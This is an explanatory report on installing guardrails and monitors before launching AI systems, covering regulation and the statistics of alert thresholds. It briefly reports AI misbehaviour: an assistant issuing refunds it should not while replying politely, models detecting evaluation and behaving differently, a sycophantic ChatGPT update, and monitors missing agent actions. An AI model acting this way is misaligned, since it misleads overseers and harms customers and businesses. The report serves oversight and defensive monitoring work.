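# Guardrails and monitors installed before an AI system goes live: how alert thresholds are set and how quality, bias, performance and usage are tracked

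## What guardrails and monitors are, and why they are installed before launch

Before an organisation launches an AI system, it can add automatic checks. Guardrails check a single request, answer or action and can block it, change it or hold it for a person to review. Monitors repeat the same measurement of the running system, compare each result with a record of normal behaviour, and raise an alert when it differs too much.

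Engineers have monitored ordinary software for decades, mostly for crashes, slow responses and overloaded machines. Those checks miss much of what goes wrong with AI. A model's predictions can get worse while it still answers on time and in the right format, without producing an error message. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, gives these silent failures as a reason why the usual software measurements are not enough.

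This report uses two invented systems as examples. The first is a lender's model, trained on past loans, that estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or stop repaying. The lender approves applicants with low estimates, refuses those with high ones, and sends borderline cases to a loan officer. The second is a retailer's customer-service assistant, built on a language model, that looks up orders and company policies, answers questions, and can issue refunds.

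### Single items and long-run patterns

If a customer talks the assistant into refunding £900 for a £90 kettle, a guardrail that compares each refund with the price of the order stops the payment before any money leaves. But if the assistant starts granting refunds of ordinary size to customers who do not qualify, a few more each week, each one passes the guardrail. The problem shows up only when a monitor counts refunds over several weeks and compares the count with earlier weeks.

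*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) defines a runtime guardrail as a control that intervenes during execution by allowing, denying, delaying, escalating or reshaping an action. According to the paper, a rule suits a guardrail when the harm must be prevented in advance, software can observe the relevant facts, and the rule is precise enough to need little judgment. "No refund above the order value" meets all three conditions, but "Treat applicants of all ages fairly" does not, because nobody can see an unfair pattern in one decision.

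A monitor cannot prevent anything. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) holds that a monitor with the power to block is no longer a monitor. The paper also argues that when a monitor sees 99% of the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out long chains of actions, it becomes more likely to have missed something with every step. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one of a hundred actions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That is a good reason not to rely on a monitor to catch each dangerous action, but a much weaker reason not to use one to spot trends, since a rise in bad refunds will show up even in a modest sample.

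People in the field use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. Computer scientists distinguish runtime verification, which observes and analyses an execution, from runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) keeps that distinction but applies the word "monitor" to step-by-step checks. Naveed and colleagues treat guardrails as part of the monitoring process, as one way to respond to a problem. Anyone comparing products therefore has to find out whether a given "monitor" can stop anything.

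Guardrails and monitors work together because a guardrail's log supplies data for a monitor. The system described in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) records each decision, the policy version it applied and how long the decision took. Operators then track the share of requests blocked. A sudden rise in that share could come from an attack, a new kind of customer or a badly written rule.

### The six parts of a monitor

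A chart on a screen that nobody has agreed to look at is only part of a monitor. A complete one has six parts, shown here for the lender with invented figures:

1. A signal, the quantity to measure: the share of applications the model approves.
2. A baseline, which stands for normal: 64%, the share the model approved when the lender ran the past year's applications through it.
3. A threshold, the value that triggers an alert: a weekly share below 59% or above 69%.
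4. A schedule: every Monday morning, for the week before.
5. A named owner: the head of credit risk, with a deputy for absences.
6. An agreed action: check the incoming data the same day, and send more applications to loan officers until someone has found the cause.

Whether an alert is raised depends on both the baseline and the measurement. An approval rate of 60% raises no alert here, but it would have triggered an inquiry if the lender had used an unusually good quarter, with 70% approved, as its baseline. Naveed and colleagues therefore treat choosing the signal, baseline and threshold as a separate stage before any data collection.

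The right schedule for checks depends on how quickly evidence arrives and how much harm a delay would do. Loan decisions come in slowly and their results take months, so weekly checks are reasonable for many of the lender's signals. The assistant may hold thousands of conversations in an afternoon, so its refund count needs hourly checks.

Owners and actions are easy to leave out because software doesn't supply them. In the same review, alerting was fully automatic, but people still did much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating alerts. Thirty of the sources reported organisational and skill gaps, such as unclear responsibilities. The most common complaint, reported by 31 sources, was trouble tracing a fault to its origin.

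### Ground truth, false alarms and drift

Ground truth is the real outcome or correct answer against which an operator can judge an output. For the lender, it is whether the borrower repaid, which takes months or years to learn. The lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. For the assistant, it is the answer that the retailer's policy supports, which somebody has to look up. Naveed and colleagues note that acting on a prediction can also destroy the evidence. If an officer phones a borrower whom the model rated as risky and agrees easier payments, and the borrower then repays, the warning looks like a mistake even if it was correct.

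A false alarm is an alert or a block when nothing is wrong. A missed problem is one that triggers no alert or block. Adjusting a threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. Logs alone don't show how often either occurs. Suppose the assistant's guardrail blocks 200 of 10,000 messages. The block rate is 2%, but that doesn't show how many blocks were mistaken. If staff read all 200 and find 50 harmless messages, a quarter of the blocks were false alarms. To estimate the missed problems, they must also read a sample of the 9,800 messages that went through. *Persona Guardrail* makes the same point about its own block rates, which its developers use to find cases worth investigating, not as error rates.

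Drift is a change over time, and it comes in three forms:

- Feature drift is a change in the inputs. The lender advertises at universities, and the average applicant becomes younger and poorer.
- Prediction drift is a change in the outputs. The model's average estimate of default climbs from 6% to 9% within a month.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and true outcomes. Living costs jump, and borrowers with the same recorded income and debts as last year's now default more often.

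Concept drift affects language models too. If the retailer cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30, an answer that was correct becomes wrong, even though customers are asking the same question.

Of the three, concept drift bears most directly on whether the model is still right, but it is the hardest to detect because doing so requires ground truth. Operators largely monitor what they can measure, and Naveed and colleagues found concept drift monitored in only two of the 94 sources they reviewed, while feature and prediction drift were among the most common signals. A shift in inputs may be harmless if the model scores students as well as anyone else, and a model can stop working even when its inputs are steady.

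### What to watch in the two examples

A sensible operator would choose signals from several parts of the system, since a fault in one often comes to light in another.

| Kind of signal | Loan model | Service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing or impossible values; shifts in income, age and loan size | New topics; whether the search step finds the right policy document |
| Performance or quality | Missed first payments, then defaults, compared with the model's estimates | Share of sampled answers that are correct and supported by the policy |
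| Outputs and actions | Average score; share of applications approved | Refunds issued; failed or repeated calls to the order system; blocks by each guardrail |
| Bias | Approval and error rates by group | Answer quality by customer group, such as language |
| Usage | How often loan officers overrule the model; use for loans it was not built for | Handovers to staff, repeat contacts, complaints, abandoned conversations |
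| Service | Response time; failed requests | Response time; cost per conversation |

The assistant needs separate monitors for its search step and its answers. If it gives a customer the wrong returns period, it may have found an outdated document or misread the right one, and each error needs a different fix. Its actions also need monitoring, because it can send a polite and accurate final message after issuing a refund it should not have issued.

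### Why testing before launch is not enough

Both organisations would test their systems before release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why such testing leaves gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the study in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with federal agencies, outside experts and members of a NIST consortium, and its staff collected 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and staff did the same with excerpts from the papers. The study describes what practitioners find difficult, based partly on workshop notes, and does not measure how often monitoring succeeds or fails.

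Rao and colleagues give several reasons why tests fall short. Testers work in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. Generative models can respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that small changes in a prompt's wording can change results substantially, and that evaluators may give a model weaker tools or less computing time than later users will. Most of these problems concern systems like the assistant. A conventional loan model normally gives the same application the same score every time, but its tests cannot cover future economic conditions.

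Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two problems that the company's extensive testing missed at first. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep its messages short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the instructions to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the change four days after release. A separate bug made the assistant lose track of its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and the company's own everyday use did not catch it.

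Rao and colleagues divide the monitoring of live systems into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether outputs are of high quality and the system is transparent to people
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it meets laws, standards and other rules
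- large-scale impacts: how it affects people well beyond the single interaction

None of the six categories is specifically for bias between groups. A participant's question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others appears under large-scale impacts, so a lender that used the six categories as a checklist could easily overlook this kind of bias.

The authors call best practices, validated methods and common terminology "nascent". Participants wanted help with the basics: how to establish a baseline, how large a deviation should prompt action, how to detect drift, where to find reliable ground truth, and who should do the monitoring. One said it was unclear what the plan is "for when an anomaly is detected". There is not yet a standard set of monitors to copy, so an organisation has to make most of these choices itself.

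### Why installation belongs before launch

An operator that installs monitors only after real users have shown what goes wrong may have no baseline to compare with. In August 2025 users began to report worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the early reports were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. The investigation began only late that month, and it uncovered three bugs. Anthropic described the same difficulty with the complaints about Claude Code that started in March 2026. With a recorded baseline, an operator can see how much complaints vary when nothing is wrong. An overall average might still have been too coarse in the Claude Code case, because three changes had affected different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a general decline. Separate baselines for each software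 version and type of session would have had a better chance of distinguishing them.

Such a breakdown depends on logs. The lender has to store each application as the model received it, the score, the model version and an identifier that links the decision to the repayment record a year later. If it starts storing these in month six, it cannot recover the earlier data. The retailer has to log what the assistant told the customer, which document it consulted and which actions it took. Some of this is personal data, so both companies have to decide in advance who may see the logs and how long to keep them.

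It is easier to agree on a limit for complaints or wrong refunds before launch, because enforcing it afterwards may mean withdrawing a product that managers have announced and customers enjoy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a decision made under similar conditions. An update to the model behind ChatGPT had done well in most offline tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and it launched the update because of the favourable results. It began to withdraw the update within three days.

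User ratings were a poor safeguard here because the update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which can favour agreeable answers. A sycophancy measure with a limit fixed in advance would have given the uneasy testers evidence to weigh against those ratings. It is impossible to know whether this would have stopped the launch, and one case cannot show that early limits work in general. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when trial results look good.

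Limits chosen before launch will sometimes be wrong, because they rest on old data or a short trial. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking them against a later period and reviewing them when the model, the data or the season changes. If the lender records each change to a limit, the reason for it and who approved it, a colleague can later tell whether the change was a correction or was made to silence an alert.

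## What rules ask for and what organisations install

Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect many organisations to plan their monitoring before an AI system goes live. The rules described here apply to different organisations and carry very different consequences, but none of them gives a number at which an alert should go off. (Bias-audit laws, which prescribe what to calculate, come up under "Monitoring bias between groups".)

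### Guidance for US banks

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on managing models, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the lender in our example were a US bank of that size, the guidance would cover its default model. A fixed rule, such as refusing every applicant under 18, would not count as a model.

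Banks generally validate a model before they first use it, checking how reliable it is and where its limits lie. The regulators accept that a bank may sometimes have an urgent business need to use a model before validating it. In that case they recommend telling the people concerned about the model's limitations and choosing suitable controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Monitoring then partly replaces validation when the bank knows least about how the model normally behaves.

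Once the model is running, the bank compares its outputs with real outcomes. If errors persist outside "the banking organization's established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The bank sets those thresholds and decides how often to check, depending on the kind of model, the arrival of new data and how much depends on the results. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

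Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance. According to a footnote, they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank with no drift monitor is therefore unlikely to face supervisory action unless its management of model risk leads to one of these outcomes.

The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their general risk management for these systems, so a bank that ran an assistant like the retailer's would find no specific guidance here on grading the assistant's answers or limiting its refunds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.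 The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which dealt most directly with models like the lender's.

### The EU's monitoring plan

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires monitoring, but only by providers of high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is put to a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of one. A lender that trains its own model and puts it to use is the model's provider. The retailer's assistant would not normally be high-risk on either ground.

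*Article 72*, as amended and published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Since the provider must draw up that documentation before selling or using the system, the plan has to exist before launch. The article sets no metric, schedule or threshold. It requires only that the monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

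Some providers already have similar duties. A medical device maker may add the AI elements to the monitoring plan that device law requires, if the result protects people equally well. Financial institutions may do the same with the internal procedures that EU financial law requires.

The original Act empowered the Commission to impose a binding template for the plan. Lawmakers removed that power through a set of amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), because they thought the EU should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary and providers should be free to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before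 the first high-risk duties begin. A provider planning to launch that December will probably have to draft its plan first and compare it with the template afterwards.

### When Article 72 takes effect

The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and published timelines give different dates for Article 72. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online tracker of digital laws, gives 2 August 2026 for products under Annex I, Section A.

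The amended Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with exceptions. One exception postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, which that exception does not mention, so the tracker is right that Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026.

In practice, however, the article has no effect yet. Section 1 of Chapter III sets the test for whether a system is high-risk, and Section 2 sets the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. Neither applies before December 2027. Article 111(2) supports this reading. If a high-risk system reaches the market before those rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if they later change its design significantly. The amendments do not state this conclusion outright, but any other reading would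 require providers to monitor compliance with requirements that nobody has to meet.

The tracker probably describes the date as "brought forward" because the wording changed. The original Article 113 delayed the test for products, together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", until 2 August 2027. That phrase was broad enough to include Article 72, but the new exception names only the three sections of Chapter III.

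For planning purposes, the lender's date is 2 December 2027 and a medical-device maker's is 2 August 2028. A lender that launches in November 2027 can run its model without an Article 72 plan as long as the design does not change significantly. If it retrains the model every year on newer loans, it will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

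One part of the amendments concerns guardrails and takes effect earlier, on 2 December 2026. From then, a provider may not market an AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The lawmakers' examples include filters, guardrails on prompts and ways to detect abuse. They consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Again, there is no maximum failure rate, but a provider can hardly demonstrate prevention without measuring how often its guardrails fail.

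### US federal agencies

The US government has stricter rules for its own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" uses, where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An agency's use of a model like the lender's to decide on federal loans would be presumed high-impact. Intelligence agencies are exempt.

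Before deployment, the agency must test the system under conditions that reflect its expected use and complete an impact assessment. The assessment includes the expected benefit, the quality of the data, a schedule for reassessment and comments from a reviewer who did not work on the system. A named official then signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system, its data or its setting, using signals and thresholds that it chooses.

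An agency that does not follow these practices must stop using the system unless it has an exemption or a waiver. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement by explaining in writing why meeting it would increase risk or obstruct critical work. The agency has to renew each waiver every year and publish a summary of it.

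Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. The news site FedScoop asked 28 of them whether they had. Some had met the requirements, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Others had reclassified some of their uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use is cheaper than installing a monitor, but it can also be correct, and an official has to justify it in writing for uses on the memorandum's list. The agencies were reporting on whether they themselves had followed the required steps, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the monitors would catch a fault.

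### What published monitoring systems cover

The review by Naveed and colleagues is the broadest recent account of the monitoring that people build and sell. The researchers searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 results from Google. They kept 37 academic sources and 57 others from 7,186 records and a further search through references and citations. Of these 94 sources, 39 were websites for monitoring tools. The researchers left out methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used.

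These figures count publications, not organisations. A product with thousands of customers and one with a dozen each count once, so the review cannot show what share of companies monitor anything. It shows which kinds of monitoring are available and what evidence supports them.

The researchers divided an AI system into five layers:

- preprocessing, where software prepares the data, such as converting an applicant's weekly pay into annual income
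- inference, where the model turns that input into a score or an answer
- the agentic layer, where a system plans and carries out several steps, such as finding an order and then refunding it
- serving infrastructure, the computers and networks that run the system
- the application and business layer, where the output affects customers and the organisation's results

Inference received the most attention and serving infrastructure the least. None of the 94 sources covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. This matters less for the lender than for the retailer, because a conventional loan model has no agentic layer, so four layers would be full coverage. For the retailer's assistant, any gap makes faults harder to trace. If refunds rise, a chart of refunds alone will show only that they have changed. To find out why, the retailer needs to connect the payments with the tool calls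 that made them and the policy document that the assistant consulted.

Coverage of the signals was just as uneven. The most common were service measures such as response time and cost, followed by input changes, safety and output changes. Data quality and predictive accuracy also came up often. Fairness and bias appeared less often, and concept drift appeared in only two sources.

Tools for monitoring fairness exist despite the low figure. Seventeen sources offered some way to monitor fairness, safety or related concerns, while only four described gaps in such monitoring as a problem. The researchers suspect that the small number of complaints reflects a narrow view of what to monitor rather than a solved problem. A lender could buy a product that compares error rates between groups and never switch that feature on. It may also lack the data on applicants' backgrounds that the comparison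 needs, although the EU's amendments widened the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias.

The review lists 60 monitoring tools, including 24 commercial online platforms and 22 open-source tools. Sources most often covered tools for setting thresholds, collecting data, sending alerts and displaying charts. Far fewer described tools for finding or fixing the cause of a problem. Most automatic responses were either guardrails that block or change an output, used mostly with generative AI, or retraining, used mostly with conventional models. Neither response would fix a broken data feed or an outdated returns policy.

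### How much evidence stands behind the tools

Of the 94 sources, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool, and the other 16 reported practitioners' experience. For the 78, the review counts work that academics and companies published in research outlets separately from material published elsewhere, mostly on product websites.

| Evidence for the approach | Academic publications | Other sources | Total |
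|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Test on a public dataset | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Test on a private dataset | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Controlled study with users | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Test in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Evidence is much scarcer outside academic publishing. Forty-two of the 54 non-academic sources (78%) had no formal evaluation, compared with three of the 24 academic ones. This matters most for buyers of generative AI monitoring, because 46 of the 50 sources on generative AI were non-academic and 33 were tool websites. The retailer would find many products for its assistant but very little independent evidence for choosing between them.

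Many vendors cite how widely customers use their product. Naveed and colleagues give the examples of Coralogix, which claims more than 4,000 customer teams, and Superwise, which reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs. Such figures suggest that a tool can handle heavy traffic, but they don't show how many faults it missed or how many of its alerts were false. Another vendor, Sentry, reports that customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but Naveed and colleagues class this as a claim without a formal evaluation.

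Even researchers who ran an evaluation mostly measured technical results, such as detection accuracy and added delay. They seldom checked whether staff made better decisions or customers suffered less harm. A monitor could detect 95% of planted faults in a dataset and still be useless to a lender if its alerts arrived after the loans had been paid out.

The review has its own weaknesses. Two researchers each extracted data from half of the sources and did not calculate how far their judgements agreed. They also did not grade the sources for quality, because they wanted to include new tools that nobody had evaluated. A vendor may have tested its product privately without publishing the results, so "no formal evaluation" means only that the source reported none.

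The review draws on seven surveys of practitioners, with 720 participants in total, and eight interview studies, with 126, covering finance, healthcare, retail and other fields. It uses them to identify what people find difficult, but they do not show how many organisations have working monitors. Evidence also looks limited in medicine. Naveed and colleagues describe a 2024 review of clinical AI by Andersen and colleagues, who found little empirical evidence or practical guidance on how to monitor performance.

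### Should thresholds be fixed by law?

Regulators have good reasons for leaving thresholds to each organisation. The US bank regulators argue that similar models can pose different risks at two banks, so a practice that works at one may fail at the other. Practitioners have had similar problems with ready-made monitors. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 13 sources reported trouble adapting them to a particular setting.

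The lender's approval rate shows why even a simple alert threshold doesn't transfer well between organisations. Its weekly limits of 59% and 69% are five percentage points either side of the baseline. If the lender handles 200 applications a week, chance will trigger about six false alarms a year, but if it handles 20,000, chance will trigger practically none. However, the larger lender could start refusing an extra 600 people a week, a fall of three percentage points in its approval rate, without triggering an alert. A law that fixed the range at five points would burden the small lender with false alarms and let the large one miss a serious fault.

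The case for fixed numbers starts with the lender's incentive to set its limits so wide that they never trigger an alert. Each alert takes staff time and delays loans, while wrongly refused applicants bear much of the harm from a missed problem. An outsider can't easily tell if the limits are too wide, because "no alerts this year" could mean a sound model or a lax threshold. A common limit would make results comparable and give a supervisor something definite to enforce.

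It would also help organisations that are unsure how large a deviation should prompt action, as participants in the NIST workshops were. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, nine sources described a lack of accepted monitoring standards, and only two offered anything to address it.

Only nine tests in live production have been published, so a regulator would have little basis for choosing a threshold, and a number written into law is slow to correct. A lender choosing its own threshold knows no more than the regulator about how well the method works elsewhere, but it can test the threshold on its own past data and change it within a week.

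That advantage suggests regulating how organisations choose a threshold while letting them set the value. A supervisor could require the lender to record each limit before launch, explain it, and estimate how many false alarms it will cause and how large a fault it could miss. The small lender would then have to disclose its six false alarms a year, and the large one the 600 refusals its limit could miss. Article 72 already requires a written plan but does not require the plan to include any of this. The Commission could ask for this information in the template due in September 2027, although providers would not have to use it.

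Fixed limits are easier to justify for guardrails that stop plainly wrong actions. For example, a refund larger than the price of the order is a mistake at a business of any size, so a company can set that limit without first collecting a year of data.

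## How alert thresholds are set

Every threshold trades false alarms against detection delay. A signal varies even when nothing is wrong, so a tight limit triggers alerts on ordinary variation, while a loose one lets a real fault run longer before it triggers an alert.

Suppose the lender receives 2,000 applications a week and normally approves 64% of them. The weekly share then has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 2,000), about 1.07 percentage points. Statisticians write this as one sigma. Now suppose a fault lowers the true approval rate by one sigma, so that the model wrongly refuses about 21 more people a week. If the weekly shares follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, different limits have these effects:

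| Limit either side of 64% | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the fault |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 sigma (2.1 points) | 22 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2.5 sigma (2.7 points) | 81 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 3 sigma (3.2 points) | 370 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 3.5 sigma (3.8 points) | 2,149 weeks | 161 weeks |

With the alert threshold set at two sigma, staff investigate a false alarm about every five months, and the model wrongly refuses loans to about 130 people, on average, before an alert. Raising the threshold to three sigma reduces false alarms to one every seven years, but increases the average number of people wrongly refused before an alert to more than 900.

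Statisticians call the average number of checks before an alert the average run length. According to documentation from SAS, a statistics software company, it should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift. More data improves both. With 8,000 applications a week, sigma halves and the same fault becomes a two-sigma shift, which a three-sigma limit detects in about six weeks.

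### Four ways to choose a limit

An organisation can take a limit from a law, a contract or its own policy. The retailer might decide that at most 5% of the assistant's answers may be wrong. This limit reflects how much harm the retailer will accept, but it doesn't allow for random variation between samples. If staff grade 100 answers a day and the true error rate is 4%, the sample's error rate will exceed 5% about one day in five, even though the assistant complies with the policy.

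Some in-house limits have no such reasoning behind them. *Fueling the AI SRE* (Jacek Płonka, 2026) describes how engineers at the software company monday.com could set thresholds by "whatever felt right at the moment". One team's alert went off at 70% processor use and another's at 95%. The company responded with shared alert templates for its more than 600 services.

Statistical limits are the baseline mean plus or minus k standard deviations. Engineers call these control limits and usually set k to three, which puts 0.27% of normal checks outside them. For the lender, these limits would be 60.8% and 67.2%. Its original limits of 59% and 69% are much looser, at almost five standard deviations from the mean at this volume.

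Control limits show how unusual a value is, not how much it matters. At 200,000 applications a week, a change of a third of a percentage point would trigger an alert, so a large operator also needs to decide the smallest change worth investigating.

The cost rule compares the expected cost of raising an alert with that of staying silent. Let p be the probability of a real fault, given the latest measurement. An alert wastes C_false if nothing is wrong, which costs (1 − p) × C_false on average. Silence costs C_miss if there is a fault, or p × C_miss on average. The alert is cheaper when

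p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose a false alarm about refunds costs the retailer £200 in staff time, and a missed fault costs £3,800 in wrong refunds before the next day's check. The retailer should investigate whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 200 / (200 + 3,800), or 5%.

To turn this into a limit on the refund count, the retailer has to estimate how common faults are and how much they raise the count. Suppose faults occur on 1% of days and raise the count by three sigma. A count 2.5 sigma above average is then about 20 times as likely with a fault as without one. This raises the odds of a fault from 1 in 99 to about 20 in 99, a probability of 17%, so the retailer investigates. The break-even point is just over two sigma. If faults were ten times rarer, it would be 2.8 sigma.

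These inputs are rough guesses, and C_miss is easy to get wrong. It should cover only the harm done before the next check, because staff may still find the fault then. It should also include harm to other people, such as the applicants the lender wrongly refuses.

The fourth way starts from the number of alerts that staff can investigate. If an organisation runs 200 monitors every hour with three-sigma limits, it makes 4,800 checks a day and gets about 13 false alarms. At 45 minutes each, they take nearly ten hours of work. To get only one false alarm a week, it needs an error rate of one in 33,600 checks, which means limits of roughly 4.2 sigma. The average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift then grows from 44 hours to about two months. (The arithmetic is harsher for guardrails, which score every message; see "Guardrails that check each request and answer".)

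Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, expect this balance between sensitivity and workload to become harder to strike as systems and their monitors grow. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, which they attribute to gaps in what the monitors covered. The figure doesn't show how often a monitor existed but had too loose a threshold.

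A limit of 4.2 sigma also relies on the far tail of the normal distribution, where real data often produce more extreme values than the formula predicts. It is safer to apply a proposed limit to past data without known faults and count the alerts. If the staffing cap requires a limit beyond what the policy tolerates, the organisation needs more staff or fewer monitors.

### Warning and critical levels

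Many organisations set two limits for one signal. At monday.com, the alert page sorts monitors into "OK", "Warning" and "Critical". The cost rule is one reason to do this, because the harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers.

Suppose having someone look at the refund chart costs the retailer £20, pausing automatic refunds for a day costs £2,000, and a missed fault still costs £3,800. Looking is then worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 0.5%, and pausing once it exceeds 34%. Under the earlier assumptions, those probabilities correspond to counts about 1.3 and 2.8 sigma above average. The lower limit will often trigger by chance, so it should add an item to someone's morning list and never wake an engineer at night.

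Two warnings in a row can also count as a stronger signal. Chance puts two successive values more than two sigma out on the same side only about once in a thousand checks. But each extra rule adds its own false alarms. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises against piling such rules onto an ordinary control chart, since they greatly shorten the time between false alarms. (Another kind of alert tracks how fast a service uses up an agreed allowance of errors; see "Turning alerts into action".)

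### CUSUM: adding up small changes

A three-sigma chart compares each value with the limits separately, so ten values in a row slightly above average have no effect. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. The analyst first converts each value x into y, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, and then calculates

C_i = max(0, C_(i−1) + y_i − k),

starting from zero. An alert goes off when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly. Subtracting it at each step keeps ordinary variation from building up. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, detects falls.

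The textbook chapter gives an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Its values are random numbers with a standard deviation of 5, whose mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh. They could be the assistant's average refund, in pounds, on successive days:

| Day | Average refund (£) | y | C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40.21 | −1.96 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 56.21 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.24 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
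| 4 | 60.69 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.23 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.85 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.49 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.76 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.46 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.30 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.68 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.16 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

On day 4, a single high value raises the sum to 2.13, but it falls almost to zero over the next two days. From day 8 the sum climbs steadily, and it passes 5 on day 12, the fifth day of higher refunds. A three-sigma chart would not have raised an alert, because no value reached £65.

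The chapter also compares the average number of checks before an alert:

| Size of shift | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 sigma | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift in about 10 checks, compared with 44 for the three-sigma chart, and gives fewer false alarms. In the lender's case, an average of about 220 people would lose a loan before the alert, compared with more than 900. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for large, sudden shifts, so operators often run both.

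The head start sets the initial sum to h/2 instead of zero. This is useful just after a fix or a rollback, when the fault may still be there. If the fault remains, the alert comes sooner; otherwise, the sum usually falls back to zero.

All these figures assume that the operator knows the normal mean and spread, and that one value doesn't help predict the next. iTeh's *Control charts*, a summary of a technical standard on CUSUM, lists correlation between successive values as a situation that needs special treatment. The standard also covers versions of CUSUM for event counts, which would suit complaints or failed requests.

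### Why repeated tests end in false alarms

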